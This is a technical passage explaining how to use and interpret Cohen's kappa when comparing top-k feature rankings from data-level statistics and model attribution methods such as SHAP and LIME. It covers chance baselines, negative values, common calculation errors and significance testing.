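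One more shared feature raises kappa by n/(k(n − k)). With 20 candidates that is 1.05 at k = 1, 0.27 at k = 5 and 0.20 at k = 10, so kappa is least stable when the lists are very short or very long. The remedy is to plot kappa over a range of k and judge its general level. Showing the full curve also makes it harder to pick a k afterwards because it gives a pleasing result. If a report needs a single value, the analyst should choose k in advance for a practical reason, such as the number of features people will look at. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, who typically looked at the top five to ten features.

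The curve should show kappa rather than the share of overlapping features, which reaches 100% for any two rankings once the lists include every feature. *Automated Data Engineering and Feature Selection* (2026) used sensor readings from a 3D printer to predict whether a printed part would warp, and compared the top k features by SHAP with the top k by mutual information. The lists shared no features at k = 5, about 30% at k = 10 and roughly 80–100% as k approached 25 to 30. The paper correctly concludes that the two methods select different features when the lists are short. It also describes the lists as more similar as k grows, but the rising overlap is weak evidence that the rankings agree.

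The printer data had 33 features, but the model seems to have used only 29 of them. Two unrelated lists of 25 drawn from 29 features share 86% of their features on average, and can't share less than 84%. Kappa would be −0.21 at k = 5 and about −0.07 at k = 10. With all 33 features as candidates, it would be −0.18 and about zero. So the rankings agreed no better than chance at the lengths an engineer might use, and the later rise in overlap is mostly what longer lists would produce by chance.

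### Letting the scores set the cut-off

A fixed k can separate two features with nearly equal scores, or admit a feature that scores far below the rest. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) instead uses the attribution scores to set the length of the list. The model classified pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A token made the list if its score was higher than those of both its neighbours and above the average for the input. k was the number of such tokens, so it varied between inputs and between attribution methods.

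Kamp and colleagues compared six attribution methods. Four used gradients, among them integrated gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. The other two were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the output around one input and uses its weights as attributions, and a version of SHAP. To compare two methods, they gave a token 1 if both methods selected it and ½ if only one did, left out the tokens that neither selected, and averaged the scores. This average equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard similarity, so it runs from 0.5 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Like Jaccard similarity, it doesn't correct for chance agreement.

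With a fixed k, SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially on short lists, while integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed least with the other methods. The dynamic cut-off mainly helped those two. The gain was largest over very short fixed lists, and there was no gain over fixed lists of more than five tokens.

Even that gain is doubtful. A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), reports a gain of no more than 0.02 over a fixed k of 4. The rule also selected about seven tokens per input for integrated gradients and gradient times input, compared with 4.5 to 5.7 for the other methods, and longer lists overlap more by chance. Integrated gradients agreed slightly more with a shuffled version of its own scores (0.60) than with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59).

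Kamp and colleagues fixed this by averaging only the positive scores, which raised the cut-off and shortened the lists to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens. Every method then agreed more with the others than with its own shuffled scores. The version of kappa for lists of unequal length would have revealed the problem sooner, because its chance term grows as the lists get longer.

The peak rule compares neighbouring tokens, so it only works on a sequence. Table columns and whole vocabularies have no meaningful neighbours, so a dynamic cut-off for them would need another rule, such as keeping every feature that scores above the average. The two lists would then usually differ in length, which prevents kappa from reaching 1. For a comparison between data and model, a plot of kappa over fixed values of k is easier to interpret.

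### Matching the units

Both searches must rank the same set of features. A data-level statistic usually counts words, while a language model may split "unloading" into "un" and "loading". If mutual information selects the word and SHAP selects one of its pieces, comparing the lists will show no match. SHAP values are additive, so one can sum the values of a word's pieces in each text before taking the absolute value. Treating the word as one unit when calculating SHAP is better still, because the summed values of the pieces don't always equal the value the whole word would receive.

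Coarser units can also make agreement look better than it is. Kamp and colleagues found that methods often picked different tokens from the same phrase. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", and in 899 of those, gradient times input selected the determiner. Counting phrases instead of tokens raised average agreement under the original dynamic rule from 0.61 to 0.69. But an average input had 24 tokens and only 15 phrases, so chance agreement rose too. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance from lists of four tokens, which gives a margin over chance of 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases. Their shuffled scores are a fairer baseline because they keep the actual list lengths. These averaged 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, which leaves a margin of about 0.03 in both cases.

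Tabular data have a similar problem with categorical variables. Most models need numbers, so analysts often replace a categorical variable with several columns of zeros and ones, a step called one-hot encoding. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) uses 11 variables describing each of 32,581 loan applications. One-hot encoding turned home ownership into three columns and loan purpose into five, which made 17 columns in all. Mutual information could rank the 11 original variables, but SHAP on this model ranks the 17 columns, and a variable split into five may have no single column near the top. Both rankings must cover the same n features. One can either calculate the data-level statistic for each column (n = 17) or add up the attributions of each variable's columns in each example (n = 11).

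The data and model rankings must also treat signs the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of four features with attributions of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The second feature ranks first by absolute value but last by signed value. The paper also shows two sets of attributions whose absolute values have a rank correlation of 1.00 but whose signed values have a correlation of −0.83. Mutual information and chi-square have no sign, so the model-level ranking should use absolute values. If direction matters, one can use a signed statistic such as log-odds and make two comparisons, one for features that favour the label and one for features that count against it.

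Applicant income in the credit model shows why absolute values are needed. It ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value, but its attributions had their more common sign in only 53% of the explained cases. Pratama and Tseng point out that some of this variation is legitimate, because income can raise or lower the predicted risk depending on the size of the loan.

### One kappa or an average of many

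An analyst can combine attributions into one global ranking and calculate a single kappa, or calculate a kappa for each input and average them. The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose two attribution methods score 20 features, and k is 2. On half the inputs, the first method gives feature A a score of 1.0 and feature C a score of 0.1, while the second gives B 1.0 and D 0.1. On the other half, the methods swap scores. Averaged over all inputs, both methods rank A and B highest, so the global kappa is 1. On each input, however, their top-two lists share no features, so the average kappa is −0.11.

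Conversely, two methods could select the same features on every input but produce different global lists because they assign their largest scores to different inputs.

Mutual information gives one ranking for the whole dataset, so it is natural to compare it with one global ranking from the model. For text, one can also compare single inputs by ranking the words in a review by their mutual information in the whole dataset, then comparing the top k with the top k by SHAP for that review. The average kappa then measures whether the model relies on the most predictive words available in each review, rather than whether it relies on the most predictive words overall.

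The candidate features are the words in the text when the lists describe a single input, and the whole vocabulary when the lists are global. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words in news sentences that averaged about 44 words, so unrelated lists would share about a quarter of their words by chance. The vocabulary had more than 95,000 words, so the chance overlap between two global lists of 11 would be close to zero. When the number of candidates n and the list length k are the same for every input, the average kappa equals the kappa of the average overlap. This no longer holds when the texts differ in length. Kappa is undefined for a text with k or fewer words, because both lists contain every word.

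### Weighted kappa and rank correlation

Kappa on two top-k lists ignores order. "Masterpiece" ranks first in the film-review data and fourth in the model, and kappa would be the same if it ranked fifth. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968 for ordered categories, treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, write it as

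κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

When one rater puts an item in category i and the other puts it in category j, the penalty is |i − j| with linear weights and (i − j)² with quadratic weights. Critics call the weights arbitrary because the choice affects the result. For example, when two observers rated the same teacher on 35 items with a four-point scale, kappa was 0.61 without weights, 0.68 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights.

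For two complete rankings, quadratic weights lead to a familiar measure. Treat each of the n ranks as a category. If there are no ties, each method uses every rank exactly once. Let d be the difference between a feature's two ranks. The average observed penalty is Σd²/n. For two ranks drawn independently from 1 to n, the average squared difference is (n² − 1)/6. Therefore

κ_w = 1 − (Σd²/n) / ((n² − 1)/6) = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

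Weighted kappa equals Spearman's rank correlation when both methods rank all the features without ties and the penalty is the squared difference in rank. For example, if one method ranks five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences sum to 4. The observed penalty is their mean, 0.8, and the penalty expected by chance is 4, so kappa is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8, the same as Spearman's correlation.

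The results of de Raadt and colleagues also imply that quadratic kappa equals Spearman's correlation for two complete rankings without ties. Quadratic kappa equals the ordinary correlation when the two sets of scores have equal means and variances, as such rankings always do, and Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. Warrens, in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, proves a more general link, in which the weights may depend on the data. Ties break the equality with Spearman's correlation. If many words have an attribution of exactly zero and share an average rank, the model-level ranks vary less than the data-level ranks, and a positive quadratic kappa falls slightly below Spearman's correlation.

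Kappa on the top lists and Spearman's correlation on the full rankings are related, but they can give very different results. For example, if two rankings of 100 features differ only in that the top five swap places with the next five (1 with 6, 2 with 7, and so on), Spearman's correlation is 0.998, but the top-five lists have no features in common and their kappa is −0.05. Spearman's correlation penalises a swap between ranks 99 and 100 as much as a swap between ranks 1 and 2. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, where most attributions are close to zero, it therefore mainly measures the order of words that hardly matter.

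### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the rankings. It takes the overlap share A_d of the top d features at every depth d and averages them with weights that shrink as d grows:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

The number p, between 0 and 1, is the probability that an imagined reader goes on from one rank to the next. With p = 0.8, the reader looks at five ranks on average. A feature that both methods rank first adds to the overlap at every depth, so an early match counts more than a late one.

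The film-review lists have overlap shares of 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.40 at depths one to five. With p = 0.8, the weights for those depths add up to 0.67, and the weighted average of the five shares is 0.31. Unrelated rankings of 20 words would average 0.13, since rank-biased overlap doesn't correct for chance. Applying the same weights to the five kappas from the earlier table gives an average of 0.21, compared with zero for unrelated rankings. Averaging the kappas this way conveniently reduces a plot of kappa to one number, though the choice of p is as arbitrary as the choice of k.

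### Six measures of agreement between explanations

Krishna and colleagues based their six measures on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 84% counted different top features as a disagreement, 76% counted different signs and 72% counted a different order. Nearly all said that the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable. The third column of the table gives each measure's average value for unrelated rankings with random signs, and the last column gives that value for seven features and lists of five.

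| Measure | Definition | Chance value | n = 7, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that is on both lists | k/n | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists at the same rank | 1/n | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | k/(2n) | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share on both lists with the same rank and sign | 1/(2n) | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen features | 0 | 0 |
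| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | ½ | 0.50 |

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to pairs drawn from six attribution methods and averaged the results over test examples. One dataset, COMPAS, had seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants, and the main comparison used the top five. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. These two measures also have the highest values expected by chance, so the pattern may be weak evidence of how practitioners' different kinds of disagreement compare.

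The finding that rank agreement fell as the lists grew longer is more reliable. The rank agreement expected by chance is 1/n at every list length k, so chance can't explain the fall. The methods agreed more about the very top ranks than about lower ones.

The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on the news sentences, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods can differ more when there are more features. Part of the increase must come from the lower chance values, and kappa would remove that part for feature agreement. On the news sentences, the plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, which gives a kappa of about 0.48 with a chance value of 0.25.

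Agreement depended heavily on which two methods were compared. On COMPAS, gradient times input consistently matched integrated gradients but not the plain gradient. For images, LIME and SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when the features were patches of the image, while integrated gradients and another gradient method had a rank correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. These two image comparisons differ in both the methods and the units, so they can't show which was responsible for the gap.

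Pairwise rank agreement is the easiest of the six measures to misread, because two random orderings would agree on about 50% of pairs. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that LIME and a gradient method ordered 56% of feature pairs the same way in a model of Californian house prices. When they retrained the model with a penalty for disagreement between two other attribution methods, the figure rose to 79% and accuracy fell slightly. High agreement between methods may therefore result from how the model was trained.

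### SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model

Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on a model that combines five others to predict which borrowers will default. Both lists come from the model, so this isn't a comparison of data and model, but it involves all the same choices. Each method scored the same 17 columns, so n is 17. The methods shared eight of their top ten features, an overlap share of 0.80. Unrelated lists would share 0.59, so

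κ = (17 × 8 − 100) / (10 × 7) = 0.51

At k = 3 the methods shared one feature, the size of the loan as a share of income, and kappa was only 0.19.

The methods also ordered the eight shared features differently. Spearman's correlation between the orders was 0.52, and random orders would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 18% of the time. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.43, so the methods ordered 20 of the 28 pairs the same way.

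Pratama and Tseng conclude that SHAP and LIME agree on which features matter but not on their order. Once corrected for chance, however, agreement is about the same on which features matter (0.51) and on their order (0.52). The uncorrected overlap share is higher, at 0.80, because 0.59 would be expected by chance, whereas the chance value of a correlation is zero. The correlation also slightly overstates agreement on order, since it covers only the shared features. It leaves out LIME's top feature, a column for applicants who own their home, because SHAP ranked it eleventh.

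Changing the model made less difference than changing the attribution method. When Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP rankings across the five component models, the average overlap in the top ten was 0.86, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.66.

The order mattered here because the system averaged the SHAP and LIME scores and passed only the top four features to a language model, which wrote the explanation of the decision. Small differences in rank therefore determined which features the explanation could mention. Pratama and Tseng suggest combining the SHAP and LIME lists as sets instead, for example by keeping only the features that appear on both. That would work tolerably for the top ten, but at k = 3 it would leave a single feature.

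## What a negative kappa means

Kappa is negative when two top-k lists share fewer features than unrelated lists would on average. The numerator of the formula is nm − k², so kappa falls below zero when the overlap m is smaller than k²/n. For lists of five from the 20 film-review words, unrelated lists would share 1.25 words on average. Lists with one word in common have a kappa of −0.07, and lists with none have a kappa of −0.33.

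Vanbelle and colleagues describe such values with the common phrase "worse than chance", which is accurate but makes them sound more serious than they are. Two lists cannot share exactly the average of 1.25 words, so every pair falls above or below it, and one shared word is the closest possible result. When k² is smaller than n, the average is less than one feature, and any two lists with nothing in common have a negative kappa.

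Guides to kappa give conflicting advice about values below zero. The documentation for *cohen_kappa_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, treats them as chance agreement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* states that only values from 0 to 1 have any useful meaning, and *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* also considers only non-negative values to be of practical interest. JMP's *Agreement Statistic Option* (2021), a help page for statistical software, describes negative values as unusual in practice. That is plausible when people judge the same items, because two trained coders rarely agree less often than they would by guessing. But two methods that each pick ten features out of thousands can easily have none in common, which makes kappa negative, so negative values are not unusual for top-k lists.

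### The lowest possible value

If k is at most half of n, two lists can have nothing in common. Setting m = 0 gives the minimum:

κ_min = −k²/(k(n − k)) = −k/(n − k)

If k is more than half of n, the lists must share at least 2k − n features, because together they can't contain more than n different ones. Two lists of 15 from 20 features, for example, share at least 10. With m = 2k − n, the numerator becomes n(2k − n) − k² = −(n − k)², so

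κ_min = −(n − k)/k

For lists of 15, this is −5/15 = −0.33, the same as for lists of five. Kappa treats the marks "top" and "not top" alike, so comparing two lists of 15 gives the same value as comparing the five features that each method left out.

| List length (k) | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.053 | −0.0050 | −0.0005 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −0.11 | −0.010 | −0.0010 |
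| 15 | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.015 | −0.0015 |
| 50 | not possible | −1.00 | −0.053 | −0.0050 |

Two top-10 lists with no features in common have a kappa of −1 with 20 candidates, −0.11 with 100 and −0.001 with 10,000. The values differ because the overlap expected by chance is five features with 20 candidates, one with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. With 20 candidates, the model's top ten are exactly the ten features that the data-level statistic ranked lowest, whereas with 10,000, most unrelated lists would also have no overlap.

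Kuncheva notes that the index reaches −1 only when k is exactly half of n and the lists share nothing. Most comparisons can't get close to −1, so the sizes of two negative kappas are comparable only if n and k are the same.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a different minimum, −pₑ/(1 − pₑ), and concludes that kappa can take any negative value. For two lists of 10 from 100 features, pₑ is 0.82 and this formula gives −4.6, far below the true minimum of −0.11. The formula assumes that the raters disagree on every item. Two top-k lists can disagree on every feature only if n = 2k, and then the formula correctly gives −1.

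The minimum also changes when there are more than two lists. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the lower limit of Fleiss' kappa for J raters as −1/(J − 1). When two raters disagree, a third has to agree with one of them, because there are only two marks to choose from. In the driving study by Spieker and colleagues, the limit is −0.01 for the 100 tree models and −0.03 for the 32 neural networks. A value that looks like zero could therefore be the strongest disagreement possible among that many models.

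For two lists of fixed length, kappa can take only a few values. If each list has five of 20 features, the only possible negative values are −0.33 and −0.07. A value of −0.25 or −0.40 for a single pair of such lists therefore comes from another definition of chance or from a mistake.

### Leaving out the features that neither method picked

An analyst might merge the two top lists into one table, fill the gaps with zeros and calculate kappa from the result. The table then contains only the features on at least one list. There are 2k − m of these, and substituting that number for n gives

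nm − k² = (2k − m)m − k² = −(k − m)²

k(n − k) = k(k − m)

κ = −(k − m)/k = m/k − 1

Kappa can never be positive if it is calculated only over features that appear in at least one of the two lists. Two five-feature lists that share three features score −0.40, although the correct value with 20 candidate features is 0.47. The film-review lists score −0.60 instead of 0.20. If the lists are identical, kappa is undefined because the formula gives 0/0.

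The mistake creates a negative relationship through selection. If a college admits only students who are good at sport or good at exams, any student who is bad at exams must be good at sport. The two abilities then seem negatively related among its students, even if they are unrelated in the population. Similarly, the merged table includes only features that are on at least one list, so any feature missing from one list must be on the other.

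The same problem arises in medicine when doctors record only what they find. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) describes two radiologists who examined full-body scans of 84 children. Both found the same 173 lesions, one found 57 more, and the other found 19 more. Nobody counted the places where neither radiologist saw a lesion. Setting that number to zero gives a kappa of −0.129, even though the radiologists agreed on most of the lesions.

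Carpentier and colleagues then tried more realistic numbers. One child had 17 lesions, so each child must have at least 17 places where a lesion could occur. Counting 17 places per child raises kappa to 0.789. The radiologists found lesions at 95 distinct sites across the whole group, and counting 95 places per child raises kappa to 0.815. As the number of places increases further, kappa approaches 0.820.

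The radiologists' lists differ in length, so their kappa isn't exactly m/k − 1, but it still can't be positive. In a two-by-two table, kappa has the same sign as the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells. If the joint-negative cell is zero, the first product is zero. Radiologists can only estimate that cell, but an analyst comparing features can calculate it exactly as n − 2k + m.

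### Comparing the lists position by position

Standard kappa functions take two columns of labels with one row per item. By default, scikit-learn uses every label that appears in either column as a category. If an analyst passes in the two ordered lists of words, the function treats each rank as an item and each word as a category. It checks whether both lists have the same word in first place, the same word in second place and so on.

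Let r be the number of positions where the lists have the same feature. The observed agreement is r/k. Each feature on both lists takes up 1/k of each column, so it adds 1/k² to the agreement expected by chance, which comes to m/k² in total. Kappa is then

κ = (r/k − m/k²)/(1 − m/k²) = (kr − m)/(k² − m)

If both methods pick the same five features but put none of them at the same rank, then r = 0 and m = 5, and the function returns −5/20 = −0.25. Two lists with no features in common score higher, at 0. If no positions match, each additional shared feature lowers the score when it should raise it.

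The table shows both mistakes for lists of five from 20 features, assuming no matching positions in the last column.

| Features on both lists (m) | Correct kappa | Only listed features counted | Position by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.07 | −0.80 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.73 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 1.00 | undefined | −0.25 |

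The position error is easy to miss because the function runs normally and returns a plausible number. A small negative value looks like the result of comparing two unrelated lists, and scikit-learn's explanation of values below zero would support that reading. To avoid both errors, the analyst should make two columns of n entries, with one row for each candidate feature in the same order, and enter 1 for each feature in the top k and 0 for every other feature. It also helps to test the code on two copies of one list in different orders, which should give a kappa of 1.

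### Rank correlations over the combined lists

Rank correlations have a similar bias when they are calculated using only the features that appear on at least one list. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, looked for small sets of examples that would train a language model to follow instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate patterns, also called features. Rankings of these features can be compared in the same way, even though the features aren't inputs to the model.

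Swift and Psounis ranked 65,536 features by how strongly and consistently they appeared in each of two instruction datasets. They took the top k features from each dataset and calculated Spearman's correlation over the combined list. They gave any feature missing from one list a rank of k + 1 in that list. The top five and top ten were identical for both datasets. The table shows the longer lists, with kappa calculated from the overlaps.

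| List length (k) | Shared features | Expected by chance | Kappa | Spearman over the combined lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 53 | 0.6 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| 500 | 207 | 3.8 | 0.41 | −0.44 |
| 1,000 | 643 | 15 | 0.64 | −0.31 |

At k = 500 the lists share 207 features, compared with about four expected by chance, yet the correlation is −0.44. Swift and Psounis correctly call the negative values an artifact of giving absent features rank k + 1. Each feature on only one list has a good rank there and the worst possible rank on the other, which pushes the correlation down.

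This bias gives two lists of k features with nothing in common a correlation of −6k²/(7k² − 1), if tied features share an average rank, as is standard. That is about −0.86 for lists of five or more, whatever the number of candidates. Two unrelated rankings of 65,536 features would overlap very little at the lengths in the table, so they would score about −0.85. Compared with that baseline, −0.44 is evidence of strong agreement.

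Over all 65,536 features, the correlation between the two datasets was 0.91. Neither this correlation nor kappa on the full candidate set has that bias.

### Systematic disagreement

Even after coding errors are ruled out, a single negative kappa can't show that two methods tend to avoid each other's choices. Some analysts do read it that way, including Spieker and colleagues, who explain a negative value as worse than chance, "implying systematic disagreement".

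In the earlier example, two rankings of 100 features are identical except that the top five have swapped places with the next five. A contrasting case is a model-level ranking that is the data-level ranking in reverse.

| List length (k) | Kappa if the top five swap with the next five | Kappa if the ranking is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| 50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

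At k = 5, a nearly identical ranking and a completely opposite one have the same kappa. Longer lists immediately distinguish them.

To show systematic disagreement, an analyst would need an overlap so far below the chance level that unrelated lists would rarely produce it. The shortfall should persist across a range of list lengths and recur in new samples of the data and in retrained models. If the disagreement extends beyond the top of the rankings, the correlation over all candidate features should also be negative. A confidence interval would help, but Vanbelle and colleagues cite a review of 49 studies of fetal heart monitoring, few of which reported one.

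A negative kappa can mean little, because it can result from a shortfall of less than one shared feature. In the 3D-printer study, which had 29 candidates, the lists shared no features at k = 5. Kappa was −0.21, the lowest possible, but unrelated lists would share only 0.86 of a feature on average. At k = 10, the lists shared three features, compared with 3.4 expected.

Whether kappa can be negative also depends on how chance is defined. The fair-coin version of kappa is 2p₀ − 1, so it is negative only if two methods disagree on more than half of all candidate features. Two lists of k features differ on at most 2k candidates, so this version can't be negative when k is a quarter of the candidates or less. If Spieker and colleagues used it, kappa for their neural networks, which had 45 features, could not have been negative at any list length up to 11, even if every pair of models had picked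 completely different features, so a positive value would not be evidence against systematic disagreement.

### Complementary information

Kappa measures the agreement between two lists, not what their features contribute together. Two lists with little in common may contain complementary information, making it better to use both than either alone, but a negative kappa doesn't show that they do. Suppose a weather dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If one method picks the Celsius column and the other picks the Fahrenheit column, those choices count as a disagreement, even though the second column adds no information.

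If the claim is about predicting the label, an analyst can test it by training one model on each list and another on both, then comparing their accuracy on new data. The combined model may do better just because it has more features, so a fair comparison would also include models trained on an equally long list from each ranking alone. Only an improvement over those models would show that combining the two methods helps.

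Sometimes "complementary" means only that one list describes the data and the other describes the model. That is true of any such pair, whether kappa is −0.3 or 0.9, so a negative kappa isn't further evidence that the lists are complementary.

*Beyond feature attribution* (2026) applies the optimistic reading to a correlation. It presents localized CBFI, a method for finding combinations of features that reduce a model's prediction errors. On classification tasks, the method's scores correlated strongly with SHAP, which the paper treats as a basic check that the method works. On complex regression tasks, where a model predicts a number, the correlation was below 0.3. The paper treats this as a success too, because SHAP divides up a prediction while localized CBFI is based on errors.

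The two methods measure different things, so a low correlation doesn't prove a fault. But random scores would also have a low correlation with SHAP. If both high and low correlations are treated as evidence for a method, the correlation doesn't test it. The paper also makes a more testable claim, that a negative score means a feature increases the model's error in its local context. Removing or replacing those features and measuring the error on new examples would show whether the method finds something useful that SHAP misses.

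Different lists can also reflect different but equally good reasons for a prediction. Spieker and colleagues give the example of a car that should stop both because a person is on the crossing and because a ball is rolling into the street. A model that relies on the person and another that relies on the ball could both be right, or one of them could have picked up an accidental pattern in the training data. Kappa can't distinguish these cases, and Spieker and colleagues say that their dataset can't either.

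### Checking a reported negative value

1. Find n, k and m, and compare the overlap m with k²/n. If the shortfall is less than one feature, the minus sign means very little.
2. Calculate the lowest possible value, which is −k/(n − k) when k is at most half of n. A Cohen's kappa below that for two lists of equal length is a mistake.
3. Compare the value with m/k − 1. If they match and some candidates are on neither list, the calculation probably left those candidates out.
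4. Compare it with (kr − m)/(k² − m), where r is the number of matching positions. A match suggests that the code compared the lists rank by rank.
5. Check how many lists the value covers and which definition of chance it uses, since both change the lowest possible value.
6. Recalculate kappa at other list lengths, on new samples of the data and with retrained models before calling the disagreement systematic.
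7. If the report calls the lists complementary, look for a test on new data in which using both beats an equally long list from either ranking.

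## Telling a low kappa from chance and unstable rankings

A low kappa between the data-level and model-level lists may reflect a real difference between what predicts the label and what the model uses. It may also be due to chance, because short lists can happen to share few features or many. Or the rankings may be so unstable that running the same method again would produce a different list. An analyst can measure both effects before looking for a deeper explanation.

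### The distribution of kappa for unrelated lists

Suppose the data-level list is fixed and the model-level list is a random draw of k features from the n candidates. The overlap m then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(m) = C(k, m) × C(n − k, k − m) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. The 20 film-review words can form 15,504 different lists of five, and the table shows how many of those lists share each possible number of words with the data-level list.

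| Shared words | Kappa | Number of lists | Probability | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 3,003 | 19% | 100% |
| 1 | −0.07 | 6,825 | 44% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4,550 | 29% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1,050 | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 75 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.006% | 0.006% |

The two film-review lists share two words, and 37% of pairs of unrelated lists would share at least two. Even three shared words, which would give a "moderate" kappa of 0.47, would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

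The mean of m is k²/n, so the mean of kappa is zero. The standard deviation of m is k(n − k)/(n√(n − 1)). One more shared feature raises kappa by n/(k(n − k)), and multiplying the two expressions gives

SD(κ) = 1/√(n − 1)

The standard deviation of kappa under chance does not depend on the list length, k. It is 0.23 with 20 candidate features, 0.10 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000.

Going straight from the standard deviation to a probability is risky, because the distribution is lopsided when k is a small part of n. Two top-10 lists from 10,000 words that share one word have a kappa of 0.099, which is ten standard deviations above zero. Under a normal curve that would be practically impossible, but it happens to about 1% of unrelated pairs. The exact probability is easy to calculate. *An overlapping set of genes is regulated*, a study of lung development, gives the command for the statistical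 language R. For three or more shared film-review words, it is phyper(2, 5, 15, 5, lower.tail=FALSE). The first number has to be one less than the overlap. Entering 3 would give the probability of four or more shared words, which is 15 times smaller.

The next table shows the smallest overlap that fewer than 5% of unrelated pairs would reach.

| Candidates (n) | List length (k) | Overlap needed | Kappa | Probability by chance |
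|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.60 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.0% |

A kappa of 0.10 can therefore be better evidence that two lists are related than a kappa of 0.47, but it is still low. With 10,000 candidate features, the test shows only that the lists are probably related, and they may differ on nine features out of ten.

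A low kappa is harder to tell from chance than a high one. Two unrelated lists of five words from the same 20 have no words in common 19% of the time, so even an empty overlap at that length isn't significant evidence that two methods share fewer words than chance would produce. The probability of an empty overlap falls below 5% only when each list has at least seven words. In the 3D-printer study, two lists of five from 29 features had none in common, which would happen with 36% of unrelated pairs.

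### Correlated features

The hypergeometric calculation assumes that every set of k features is equally likely. Real features come in correlated groups, and a method that picks one member of a group tends to pick the others. Take an extreme case in which the 20 candidates form four groups of five near-copies, and each method's top five is always one whole group. Two unrelated methods would pick the same group a quarter of the time, with a kappa of 1, and different groups otherwise, with a kappa of −0.33. The mean is still zero, but the standard deviation rises from 0.23 to 0.58. That is 1/√(4 − 1), the value for four candidates instead of 20. Perfect agreement, which the simple calculation puts at one in 15,504, happens one time in four. (Near-copies can also swap ranks between the two levels, which lowers kappa.)

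Biologists have measured how much this matters. They often test whether a known set of genes is over-represented among the genes that differ between sick and healthy people, using the same two-by-two table as a comparison of feature lists. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* (Gatti, Barry and colleagues, 2010) shuffled the sample labels 10,000 times in each of 202 real datasets, so that every significant gene set was a false alarm. The threshold was set so that at most 5% of shuffles should produce any false alarms, but the actual share was often above 50% and sometimes above 80%. The variance of the test statistic grows in proportion to (g − 1)ρ, where g is the number of genes in the set and ρ is their average correlation, so even a weak correlation greatly increases the variance in a large set.

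The remedy was to shuffle whole samples instead of genes, which keeps the genes' correlations intact. False alarms then fell to the intended rate.

### A permutation test

A permutation test finds the null distribution by breaking the link being tested and repeating the analysis. The easiest version shuffles the feature names in one ranking. For two top-k lists, this only reproduces the hypergeometric probabilities and has the same fault. *Unsupervised gene set testing based on random matrix theory* explains that shuffling genes destroys their correlations, which makes the spread of results much too small. Shuffling feature names is still useful for measures whose null distribution has no simple formula, such as rank-biased overlap.

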